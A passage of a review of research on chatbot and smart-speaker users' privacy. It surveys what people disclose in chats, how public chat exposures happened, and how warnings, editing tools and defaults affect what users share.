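Some also trusted the company. Those who thought precautions were pointless might welcome a protection they thought would work. The woman hoped that training on her chats would spare others what she had gone through, so she would probably leave it turned on.

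Resigned people often argue that their information is already "all over the Internet", as one of Malki and colleagues' participants put it. Nine of Zhang and colleagues' participants reasoned similarly, and one compared using ChatGPT with using Instagram. The argument is reasonable for a home address that dozens of companies hold, but much weaker for a new symptom that a person may have mentioned only to the chatbot.

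People who distrust a company may or may not take precautions when using its products. Two of the women Kwesi and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT but distrusted OpenAI. One was not sure that OpenAI was honest about leaving her messages out of training. She still switched training off, and she also removed identifying details from her messages, which protects her even if OpenAI doesn't honor the setting. The other said that "anything I share about my mental health is probably sold" and took no precautions.

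Kwesi and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whom people hold responsible. In their interviews, people who thought users should protect themselves tended to take more precautions than those who left it to companies or the government. These two women do not fit the pattern, since the careful one held companies responsible and the one who did nothing warned that "the only person that will care about you is you". With 21 participants, it is hard to say whether the pattern would hold in a larger group.

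### People who did not choose the device

Weighing risks in these ways requires a choice, and smart speakers also record people who never chose to have one. For *Owning and Sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 19 people in the UK, mostly students and young professionals. Ten lived with a speaker and nine had come across one as visitors. None mentioned telling a guest about a speaker in the room or being told about one by a host, although two visitors had gone to see a friend's new device. One household kept its speaker where guests did not notice it.

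Some participants lived with a smart speaker they had not agreed to. One, a lawyer, came home to find that their partner had installed "a potential spy in the house", and pointed out that they had never accepted the company's terms because the partner had set up the account. Another discovered a flatmate's speaker when it started playing music during dinner. They objected, but later grew fond of it and came to think of themselves as an owner. Most people in this position had no access to the account, so they could not check or delete the recordings themselves.

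Guests and residents also often misunderstood where their voice commands went. Meng and colleagues asked each person to draw what happens when someone tells the speaker to turn on a lamp, and 15 of the 19 drew a process that stayed inside the home. In fact, the speaker sends the recording to Amazon or Google, which typically passes the command to the maker of the light bulb, so a guest may send data to two companies without expecting to.

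Visitors sometimes worried more about their host than about the company. Four said they would not use someone else's speaker for anything personal, such as a health question, partly because the owner might see a record of it. One of the owners in Michigan did look through what house-sitters had asked while the family was away, and called this "a little voyeuristic". Another liked to replay the children's questions and wanted to keep the recordings permanently, as other parents keep baby pictures. Lau and colleagues point out that guests and children might not approve.

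People often say they care about the privacy of others. *Award-Winning Paper*, the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of a survey by Malkin and colleagues, quotes their remark that people "seem more protective of the privacy of others" than of their own, and notes that owners considered recordings of children particularly sensitive. Chatbot users were less consistent. Two of Zhang and colleagues' participants questioned whether they should share other people's information without consent, and one said, "That's not my decision to make." Another had uploaded research data containing people's full names and personal experiences, but disliked the idea of anyone doing the same with her data.

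Lau and colleagues propose a guest mode in which a smart speaker would carry out basic requests from unfamiliar voices without keeping a log. The speaker would first have to compare the guest's voice with those of the residents, so it would still analyse the voice of someone who had not agreed to it.

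## Records of what people actually typed

Surveys and interviews depend on people remembering what they typed and being willing to admit it. Several research teams have instead read the chats, in public collections or in histories that users handed over. The share of material containing personal details ranged from about a fifth to over two-thirds across these studies, and much of that variation comes from how the teams counted.

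### What people say they share

The most detailed self-reports come from Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *AI is from the devil*. They surveyed 422 people through Prolific, about a third of them in the UK, a quarter elsewhere in Europe and a quarter in South Africa. Chatbot users rated how often, when it was relevant, they shared each of 20 types of personal data with an online service. Of these users, 138 used only online services, and 122 said they also ran a chatbot on their own computer.

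| Type of data | Had ever shared it: online services only | Had ever shared it: also ran their own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifestyle and habits | 74.6% | Over 85% |
| Job and education | 73.2% | Over 85% |
| Physical health | 60.9% | 82.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 49.3% | 75.4% |
| Mental health | 45.7% | 80.3% |
| Wealth | 38.4% | 63.9% |
| Religion | 37.7% | 70.5% |
| Account credentials | 8% | 17% |
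| Criminal records | 5.4% | 23% |

People who ran a chatbot on their own computer, where nothing they typed went to a company, shared more with online services than other users did, although half of them gave privacy as a reason for running their own. The simplest explanation is that they used the online services more, with over 70% doing so daily, compared with about 42% of the others. Some of them may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps counting an app on their phone as a local chatbot. In the first round of screening, 36% of people who used online services said they also ran a chatbot locally, which is a lot for software that takes some skill to install.

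In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% rated their conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47.0% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal questions.

### Public collections of chats

ShareGPT was a browser extension that let ChatGPT users post a conversation as a web link. Before their interviews, Zhang and colleagues analysed 50,496 conversations that people posted between December 2022 and March 2023. Microsoft Presidio, a program that looks for names, phone numbers and similar patterns, flagged about 30,000 of them. The researchers then selected 200 of the flagged conversations to check by hand, taking more from those with the most flags.

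Only 106 of the 200 sampled conversations contained personal data. The program mistook a phone number for a passport number, and it flagged celebrities such as Taylor Swift and placeholders such as 123-456-7890. If the program was right equally often across the whole collection, about 31% of the conversations contained personal data (30,000 × 0.53 / 50,496). The true figure could be lower, because the sample included more conversations with many flags than a random sample would, or higher, because the program also missed some details.

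In one chat the team read, a user who seemed to be a primary school teacher asked for a lesson plan and gave the school's name, its district and the year group, which might be enough to identify them. Another user, asking for help with faulty code, left in two phone numbers that ChatGPT didn't need. A third pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions that included both parties' names, addresses and phone numbers. A few people took care, including one who replaced every patient's name with a placeholder before asking for an analysis of patients' messages.

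For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking no more than one from each internet address. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations, whose makers gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. A commercial detector from Microsoft found personal details in over 70% of the sample, even though WildChat's makers had already run software to remove them.

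That 70% is a poor estimate of how often people reveal something about themselves. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and WildChat users often asked for stories, which include characters' names. The detector was also wrong about every string it marked as an international bank account number. Most were secret keys that let a program log in to a service such as Telegram. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the category anyway because they counted the keys as personal details too.

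The detector missed private matters that have no fixed format, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in milk. To find these, the researchers had GPT-4 sort the conversations by subject. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that a search for names and numbers would not catch, and 4.1% were about healthcare. The researchers checked 20 of the conversations GPT-4 had assigned to each subject, and on average 87% were assigned correctly. This check did not measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 had missed.

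The detector recognised personal details in 48% of the translation requests, although most users in the 2019 British survey saw no risk in online translators.

### Histories that users donated

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people on Prolific to download and share their whole ChatGPT history. Half of them lived in the United States and the rest in four European countries, and each had at least 100 conversations. The analysis covered about 756,000 turns (a turn is one message and its answer) from January 2023 to October 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked the users' messages for personal data as European law defines it and found some in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns.

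Two of the researchers labelled 262 turns by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and GPT-4o's labels matched the final ones 79% of the time. An error rate of 21% is large when the model flagged only 22% of turns. If every error had been a false alarm, the true share would be about 1%, and if every error had been a miss, it would be about 43%. Neither extreme is likely, and some errors may have been about the type of data rather than whether there was any. The paper doesn't report which kind of error was more common, so the 22% is only a rough figure.

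The most common types of personal data were location (12.9%), family and friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business (11.5%) and personal views and feelings (10.7%). The paper calls these shares of all turns, but they add up to almost 60%. They are probably shares of the flagged turns, unless a typical message with personal data contained nearly three types.

Karnam and colleagues also found that donors disclosed more data, and more kinds of data, over time. The share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5. Survey figures from 2023 or 2024 may therefore understate what people type now, even if everyone answered accurately.

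In February 2026 a team at Rutgers University collected chat histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reported personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Zaman and Garimella instructed the labelling model to assume that whatever people ask about concerns themselves unless they clearly say otherwise, so a student who asked about the symptoms of Huntington's disease for an essay would probably count as disclosing a diagnosis.

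Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations. They studied the same donors as Zaman and Garimella, so the result isn't independent evidence, but it allows a check on the labelling. Zaman and Garimella classed 5.3% of their flagged messages, about 22,700, as concerning physical or mental health. The donors had about 202,600 conversations, so by that labelling at most 11% contained health data, even if each message came from a different conversation.

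Much of the gap between 11% and 21.3% probably comes from different definitions of health data. Zaman and Hoque included diet, exercise and sleep, while Zaman and Garimella put lifestyle in a separate category. Zaman and Garimella also allowed only one label per message, so a message about both a job and an illness could count under only one of them.

| Records | What looked for personal data | What it found |
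| --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT, 200 flagged chats (Zhang and colleagues) | Software, then human readers | Personal data in 106 |
| WildChat, 5,000 chats (Mireshghallah and colleagues) | Commercial detector | Details in over 70% of chats |
| 300 donors, US and Europe (Karnam and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Personal data in 35% of chats |
| Donors in four countries (Zaman and Garimella) | Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta | Personal data in 34.5% of messages |
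| Mostly the same donors (Zaman and Hoque) | Llama 3.3 | Health data in 21.3% of chats |

### Why the reports and the records differ

Zaman and Garimella sorted messages into almost the same 20 types that Zufferey and colleagues used in their survey. The types people shared most were similar in both studies. Job and education made up 25.1% of the flagged messages and lifestyle 18.7%, and most survey respondents said they had shared each of these types.

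Users' own reports and the donated histories agree less well on passwords and other account credentials. Only 8% of Zufferey and colleagues' online-only users said they had ever shared any. In the donated histories, credentials made up 1.9% of flagged messages, or about 8,000 messages from roughly 1,250 people. A few programmers who pasted in code could account for most of these, and the model may have counted questions about a forgotten password as credentials. Zaman and Garimella don't say how many people shared each type, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

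Forgetting must explain part of any gap. The typical donor in Zaman and Hoque's analysis had sent 427 messages, and few people could list what was in them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested people's memory directly in *LLMs as Oracles*, but for kinds of request, not personal data. They asked 52 chatbot users which kinds of help with personal questions they sought most often, such as having the chatbot make a decision or help them plan one. The participants then uploaded their chat histories, 140,834 messages in all, for software to classify.

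Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of request. There were eight kinds, so six or seven people would have got it right by guessing. The mistakes also tended to be flattering. People whose three most common uses included asking the chatbot what to think or do left that use out or ranked it near the bottom in 49% of cases. The figure was 19% for asking for help in working something out. Poor memory alone should affect both kinds about equally, so a wish to look independent probably played a part, though participants may also have interpreted the categories differently from how the software applied them. Seeing their histories classified made some participants more cautious, and six said they would tell chatbots less about themselves.

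People may also disclose things without noticing. In the *Tailored to you* (2026) experiment, participants rated their conversations as equally intimate whether or not the chatbot tailored its answers to them. Judging by the chat records, though, they disclosed more when it did, especially when it remembered earlier sessions. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), an interview study of Microsoft's Copilot, participants gave the chatbot a lot of information very quickly, and none asked it what would happen to the data.

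People also don't notice everything ChatGPT saves to its memory. Zaman and Hoque checked the message just before each entry ChatGPT had saved about a donor, and found no request to remember anything in over 95% of these messages. They searched for phrases such as "remember this" in four languages, so they may have missed requests worded differently.

People's messages may reveal their age or country even if they never mention them. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves, then had a model guess each donor's characteristics from the rest. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indians and 81% of the Brazilians, many of whom wrote in Portuguese. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, partly because it treated technical questions as a sign that the donor was a man. It got the age group wrong for all 59 people aged 45 or over.

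The team also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian donors. The model predicted religion, gender and income best from searches, and age, education and voting preference best from chats. A survey that asks people what they have shared can't measure what a model can infer from it.

Unusual users could distort the records too. People may have gone to WildChat for things they didn't want linked to their OpenAI account, such as erotic stories, which would make its chats more sensitive than most. Karnam and colleagues add that WildChat users knew strangers would read their messages, which could have made others hold back. People who donate their histories had no such reason to hold back, because they wrote the messages before anyone asked for them. But donors are volunteers, usually young and heavy users, and people with the most to hide are the least likely to sign up. A downloaded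 history also presumably leaves out chats the user has deleted.

Only one small study has compared what people typed with what they knew about privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had 41 people, mostly students and staff at a London university, answer a scripted chatbot's questions about a pet, a graduation or a morning routine. The questions sought details that can identify someone or help a thief guess a password, such as a pet's name, and participants could decline any of them. Participants then answered questions about privacy risks, and 76% showed that they did not understand the basics.

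Participants who knew more did not consistently share less, and some of the more expert ones protected themselves less. However, the researchers had promised to anonymise the answers and keep them away from outside companies. Experts who believed this had little reason to withhold information, so the result doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless with ordinary chatbots.

### Chats that became public

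In 2025 many people could see for the first time what strangers had typed to a chatbot. ChatGPT lets users turn a conversation into a web page they can send to a friend. That summer the sharing window also had a tick box to make the chat discoverable, with a line in smaller type explaining that it could appear in web searches. Google then listed the discoverable chats like any other web pages.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* describes what researchers found there in August 2025, including passport numbers, medical records and employment histories that users had shared by mistake. OpenAI removed the tick box and worked to get the pages out of search results, but others had already copied them. The news site 404 Media reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

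Meta launched its AI app in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover, where people could browse other users' chats. A chat appeared there only if the user tapped one button to share it and then another to post it. In June, reporters found posts that revealed medical complaints, legal troubles and home addresses, some under the user's real name. Many of these users seemed not to know that their posts were public. Meta then added a clearer warning for users about to post.

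In every case a user had pressed a button, and nobody broke into either service. The leak at WotNot, a chatbot provider, was different because it left over 340,000 files in unprotected cloud storage in 2024. The exposures at these two services are closer to the misunderstandings about private browsing, because people misjudged what the control did even though the wording was on the screen. ShareGPT had the same problem two years before these exposures, and its operators withdrew the collection after social security numbers turned up in it.

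No study seems to have measured what the public knew, or how much people typed, before and after the 2025 exposures. The nearest evidence is an analysis by Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh of 2.5 million posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. They found that users became more aware of privacy, and more sensitive about it, after reported security incidents and the launch of some new features. Their paper appeared in spring 2025, too early to cover that summer. The posts also come from people reacting to the news, so they are little guide to the far larger number who read nothing about it.

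Karnam and colleagues' histories would allow a better test. Every message is dated and the records run past August 2025, so a researcher could compare what the same 300 people disclosed in the spring and the autumn. Disclosure was already rising, so the researcher would have to look for a break in the trend. The comparison would also miss anyone who responded by leaving ChatGPT or deleting their history.

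### Searches after the 2013 surveillance revelations

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for search engines. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft and other companies.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, compared searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. It used Google Trends, which publishes how popular a search term is over time. People rated how likely each term was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing the search would be. In the United States, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble fell by roughly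 two percentage points. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

A fall of two points is small, and Google Trends is an awkward tool for measuring it. It reports a term's share of all searches, scaled so that the busiest period equals 100, so a term can fall because people search more for other things. The Boston Marathon bombing also took place in April 2013, and searches about bombs and terrorism would probably have dropped by the summer without Snowden. The ratings help rule out explanations that don't account for why the riskier terms fell more than others, but the bombing affected just those terms.

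In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found a larger effect on Wikipedia. He used a list of terrorism-related keywords from the US Department of Homeland Security to choose 48 articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013, then tested for a sudden drop and a change of direction. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and their trend changed from upward to downward. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern.

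With so few articles, one news story can shift the total. Views of the article on Hamas jumped during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012, and Penney removed it from the main analysis because it exaggerated the effect. The page counts available at the time also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, so counts for some articles would have fallen as readers moved from computers to phones, even if nobody had become more cautious. This shift could explain a slow decline better than a sudden drop in one month, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

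Both studies counted searches or page views, not people, so they can't show how many people changed their habits or what those people knew about surveillance. Some people may have read about the same subjects elsewhere or through a service they trusted more. The studies also dealt with fear of the government, whereas someone typing about an illness may worry more about an employer or an insurer. If months of front-page news changed American searches by only about two points, a few weeks of stories about shared ChatGPT links could easily cause a change too small to detect in 300 people's histories.

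## Experiments that tell people about the risks

The Snowden revelations reached almost everyone at once, so nobody could compare people who had heard the news with people who hadn't. In an experiment, researchers can make that comparison because they decide who gets the information. Most experiments on this subject tell people about a risk and, a few minutes later, ask what they intend to do. Only a few record what people then type.

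### A video about what a voice reveals

The survey that found little awareness of voice inference among 683 British adults was also an experiment. Kröger and colleagues showed everyone a 1-minute-44-second video about what companies could work out from voice recordings. They asked 349 people both before and after the video how interested they were in starting or continuing to use a voice assistant, on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked the other 334 only after it.

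The fairest comparison is between the first group's answers before the video and the second group's answers after it, because neither group had been asked the question before. Interest was lower among those who had seen the video, but the researchers call the effect size of 0.086 very small.

The other comparison is within the group that answered twice, whose average interest fell from 2.47 to 2.11. Many of them had never wanted a voice assistant, so Kröger and colleagues also looked separately at the 151 who had been at least somewhat interested. The average for these 151 fell from 3.97 to 3.20, with an effect size of 0.590, which counts as large. The group averages imply that the other 198 people started at about 1.3 and fell by only 0.05, so nearly all the change came from people who had been interested at the start.

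The larger figure probably exaggerates the effect. People who are asked the same question again right after watching a warning may feel that a lower answer is expected. Selecting people by their first answer also inflates the fall, because some had rated their interest unusually high and would have given a lower rating the second time anyway. However, the researchers checked whether repeating the question mattered and found no significant difference between the two groups' answers after the video.

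People who already knew more about voice inference changed their minds less, as one would expect if the video worked by telling people something new. Those who were more worried after the video lost more interest. Overall, 40.7% were quite or very worried, while 38.7% were slightly worried or not worried at all. Some of the unworried thought the inferences were technically impossible, and one trusted that "privacy settings do the job".

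The audience was also unusually attentive. Of the 1,277 people who started the survey, 235 gave up and 353 failed attention checks. Viewers also had to enter a code shown at the end of the video to continue. A public information film would have no such way to keep people watching. The study did not follow up on whether the 683 participants used voice assistants any less.

### A warning before the message is sent

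Chatbots allow a more direct test, because researchers can record what people type. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's screen and added a warning panel. When someone tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, home address, date of birth or social security number, the panel listed what it had found before the message left. The user could then choose among three ways to mask each item:

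- retract it, so that a phone number becomes the label "[Phone number]"
- fake it, so that Cameron becomes Arron
- generalise it, so that an address keeps only its state and postcode, or a date of birth only its year

The panel also had buttons leading to two of ChatGPT's own settings, the training opt-out and the memory switch. People could ignore all of this and send the message unchanged.

Ten computer science students at an American university used the copy twice between March and June 2025, first without the panel and then, one to four days later, with it. They drafted emails, summarised text and searched contracts that the researchers had filled with invented personal details. The researchers did not mention their interest in privacy until the end.

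Without the panel, nobody masked anything or opened the privacy settings, although both settings were in the same place as in ChatGPT. One student left out a few details at first but then stopped doing so. With the panel, eight of the ten masked at least some of the flagged items, and three of those eight masked all of them. Four also began removing details by hand before sending.

The sample is tiny, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the panel made no difference, a student who masked in only one session would be equally likely to do so in the first or the second. The probability that eight such students would all change in the same direction is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%. The order of the sessions is a bigger problem, because every student used the panel second and practice with the tasks could have left them more attention for privacy.

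The study also can't separate the effect of awareness from that of convenience, because the panel showed students the risk and the remedy together. One student said they wouldn't normally mask details but did so here "because it has this feature". The panel was designed to ignore some sensitive details, such as bank account and insurance numbers, which allows a partial test. For most of the group, knowing about a sensitive detail was not enough without a button to remove it. Four students noticed or suspected such details and did nothing about them, and only one looked for things the panel had missed.

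### What the students remembered

For *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) also surveyed the same ten students at least a week before the first session and at least a week after the second. Before the sessions, three students mentioned masking details as a way to protect themselves, and afterwards all ten did.

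Four students used the opt-out from model training during the session with the panel, but only one of them named it a week or more later, and that student had known about it beforehand. The survey asked an open question, so the other three may have remembered the setting without thinking to mention it. Masking had taken them much longer because it required a decision for each flagged item, while the opt-out took one click.

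Before the sessions, all ten students said they could protect themselves by leaving out sensitive information, but only four said so afterwards. If the students now mask details they would once have left out, the panel may have replaced a stronger protection with a weaker one. The survey did not record what they did in their own chats.

*Privy* (2026), a study of a browser assistant that guides people through requests such as deleting their data, has a similar limit. The assistant helped people complete tasks that are hard to do alone, but the study did not establish whether they would keep doing them without it.

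### Editing a conversation afterwards

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject on which honest answers can be embarrassing. For one of three groups, the answers went straight to the researchers. The second group could freely edit their own transcripts after the interview. The third could do the same with help from an AI system that pointed out identifying details and suggested replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

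The suggestions group removed significantly more identifying information, usually by changing a name, date or place and leaving the rest of the sentence as it was. Their answers stayed as relevant and clear as everyone else's. Free editing was less reliable because some people added explanations that disclosed something new. A prompt to "check what you have shared" can therefore lead people to disclose more if it doesn't show them what to look for.

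All three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, including the group that could change nothing, so asking people how protected they felt would not have revealed the effect.

This is stronger evidence than the warning panel provides, because it includes a comparison group, real disclosures and recorded edits. But it applies imperfectly to ordinary chatbots. People edited their answers only after the interview, and the researchers also collected the unedited versions to measure the changes. A chatbot company also receives a message as soon as someone sends it, so editing it later would not take it back.

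### Preventing inferences

Masking tools look for names and numbers, but a message can reveal personal details without containing either. In *Beyond PII* (PII is personally identifiable information), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can anticipate and prevent this. They surveyed 240 US adults through Prolific in June and July 2025. Each participant read four short comments from a set of invented online posts. Each comment was chosen because a language model could infer one fact about its writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight facts.

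Participants rated the right fact as likely 48% of the time. Random clicking would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible answers counted as "likely". It would have given 2.6% of people a perfect score (0.4⁴), but 8% got all four right, so a few people did better than chance. The 14% who got none right were close to the 13% expected from random clicking (0.6⁴). People did best on location and relationship status, where over 60% were right, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

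The researchers also calculated a score that gave credit for recognising which facts a model could not infer. The average was 0.58, only 0.08 more than someone would have scored by answering "likely" to everything. Random clicking would have scored 0.40. Neither education nor how often people used chatbots made a detectable difference to the simpler score.

The researchers then told participants which fact the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer that fact, while keeping the meaning. When a model tried again on the new versions, only 28% of them prevented it from inferring the fact. This suggests that informing people is not enough to protect them, because these participants knew exactly what they were trying to hide.

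Wang and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT, which succeeded half the time. They also tried *Rescriber* (2024), a browser tool that replaces personal details in a prompt with placeholders or vaguer terms. Its placeholders worked in 24% of the comments where it found anything personal, and its vaguer terms worked in 12%. The tool was built to catch explicit details, and inference is a harder test.

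Successful rewriters found the detail that revealed the information. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch, and the model still inferred that the writer was in Munich. A participant changed the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man, which stopped the model from inferring the location.

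In a sample of 124 rewrites, 60% reworded the sentence but left the clue in, which worked in 37% of those cases. Replacing a specific term with a broader one worked in 67%, and deleting the clue worked in 63%. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the percentages are useful for comparing the methods but overstate how often each would work in general.

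For the person worried about Huntington's disease, rewording would mean typing "my dad" instead of "my father", which hides nothing. Writing "a relative has a neurological illness" would hide much more, but the chatbot could no longer explain the 50% risk the person was asking about. Asking ChatGPT to rewrite the message would send the original to OpenAI first, so a rewriting tool would have to run on the person's own device.

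Participants worked on strangers' invented comments and may have tried less hard than they would with their own. But newer models are probably better at inference than those of mid-2025, so some of the successful rewrites might now fail.

### What makes sharing a chat more acceptable

Some people would rather have rules about what a company does with their chats than rewrite every prompt. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 300 American ChatGPT users judged such rules. Although 82% of them rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, many had discussed their health or money with ChatGPT.

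Each person read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations. A computer drew seven details of each scenario at random:

- who received the conversations, from a hospital to an insurance company
- where the recipient was based (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, such as research, advertising or fighting terrorism
- which conversations were shared
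- whether the user had been asked for consent, only told, or not told
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether identifying details had been removed

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the 9,000 pairs of ratings show how much each detail affected participants' answers with the others held constant.

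| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Told, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
| Big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.28 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
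| Personalised advertising instead of improving AI for users | −0.71 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |

The paper concludes that consent mattered, but its figures suggest that people objected specifically to not being told. Telling people scored less than half a point lower on a 100-point scale than asking for their consent.

These effects are also small. A scenario with every safeguard, in which a hospital received the conversations to improve people's experience of AI, scored 41.4 for appropriateness, below the neutral point of 50. Removing all the safeguards would lower the score by about 7.5 points. Nothing in the experiment made sharing the conversations acceptable to the average participant.

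It is surprising that the recipient had no effect, since most people would presumably rather give health details to a hospital than to an advertiser. The margin of error on the technology company's figure is about 2 points either way, so the experiment would have detected a large difference. But someone reading 30 nearly identical paragraphs may stop noticing who the recipient is. Or people may object so strongly to anyone reading their chats that the reader's identity hardly matters.

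*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey of 846 adults in China about sharing mental health information from a chatbot consultation. Here too, consent strongly affected how acceptable people found the sharing, as did confidentiality. They found it much less acceptable if the information would be stored or passed on. Many of them disclosed personal information to chatbots anyway, partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that it would stay confidential.

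The American experiment measured opinions about imaginary scenarios, not whether people type less after learning that a company lacks these safeguards. Participants who worried more about privacy did not react more strongly to missing consent.

### Shorter and clearer notices

If people mainly want to be told, companies could tell them more clearly. In *Expert-Generated Privacy Q&A Dataset for Conversational AI and User Study Insights* (2025), Leschanowsky, Salamatjoo and colleagues asked Alexa 42 privacy questions, and it answered four properly. The researchers then wrote their own answers with help from legal experts and conversation designers. Their answers required the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, compared with a 16- or 17-year-old for extracts from Amazon's policies and help pages.

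Four people trained in linguistics then compared the versions. They rated one set of the new answers the most useful in 53% of the comparisons it appeared in, and Alexa's own replies the least useful in 87%. The test shows that clearer answers are possible, but it included no ordinary users and didn't measure whether readers understood more or did anything differently.

Another tool answers people's questions about a website's privacy policy while they are visiting the site. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) reports that it helped people who knew little about the risks. By contrast, browser makers' explanations of private mode mostly failed to improve people's understanding.

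*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested notices that people saw before discussing policy with a chatbot, and found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The trial concerned political opinions, not personal data, so it shows only that people can act on a brief warning.

The study also suggests that people's memory of notices is unreliable. Of the 509 participants who saw no label saying they were talking to an AI, 29.5% later said they had seen one. Almost all of them knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so they may have remembered that and wrongly recalled a label. Users could easily make the same mistake when a company asks whether they saw a privacy notice.

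### Changing the default

Informing people works only if they notice the information, understand it and act on it. A default requires none of these steps. The best measurement of the difference between informing people and setting a default comes from websites, whose owners can also refuse to let AI companies train on their content. They do this with a line of code, usually in a file that tells visiting programs which pages they may collect. Many owners never see the file because the company that runs their web shop or hosting writes it for them.

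In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) collected the files that websites can use to refuse AI training from 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, and identified who had written each refusal. Where a provider refused AI training by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites carried the refusal. Where owners had to switch the refusal on, at most 2.1% did. In the Czech Republic, providers' defaults accounted for 78% of all refusals.

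For comparison, a quarter of the British chatbot users who knew they could opt out of training had done so, which probably overestimates the share who would opt out if everyone were told about the setting. Showing people the setting itself may lead more of them to opt out. Four of the ten students with the warning panel did, but with so few people the true rate for similar students could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The other six left training on, including one who said "I would opt out of this" but changed their mind after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's own.

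The website figures don't prove that defaults would have the same effect on chatbot users. Website owners chose their providers and weren't randomly assigned a default. A shop owner may also care less about a product description than a patient does about a diagnosis, and so leave the setting alone more often. But the gap between 2% and 60% is so wide that differences between customers are unlikely to explain all of it. Defaults also matter for voice assistants, since Google's decision to stop saving audio by default protects every owner who has never opened the settings.

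*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that, because people tend to keep default settings, messaging services should train AI only on the data of people who opt in. Someone who does nothing then keeps the protection they already had. Based on their interviews about mental health, Kwesi and colleagues think teaching people about privacy can raise awareness but can't solve the problem alone, because people in distress want help without extra work.

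Even if the default setting kept chats out of training, the company would still receive and store them, its staff might still read them, and a court could still demand them. A warning before sending can keep a private detail from leaving the person's computer at all.

Companies can also undo a protective default through other features. For example, ChatGPT's feedback buttons can override an opt-out. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) reports this kind of override at two or more major providers. A person whose default was "off" would lose the protection in the same way, probably without noticing.

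A default is also weak evidence of what people want. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a refusal that a provider sets for its customers. Providers' defaults produced most of the refusals in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The effect of earlier signals, such as the Do Not Track setting in browsers, depended on whether the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's own choice. An AI company could likewise object that the user never chose a default refusal.

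People may also take less care once they feel protected. One of the students opted out of training and switched off memory, then stopped masking personal details, reasoning that OpenAI would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. Another left training turned on because they had already masked the important details. If many people treat privacy settings and masking as substitutes, a safer default setting could lead them to type more personal details, all of which would still reach the company.
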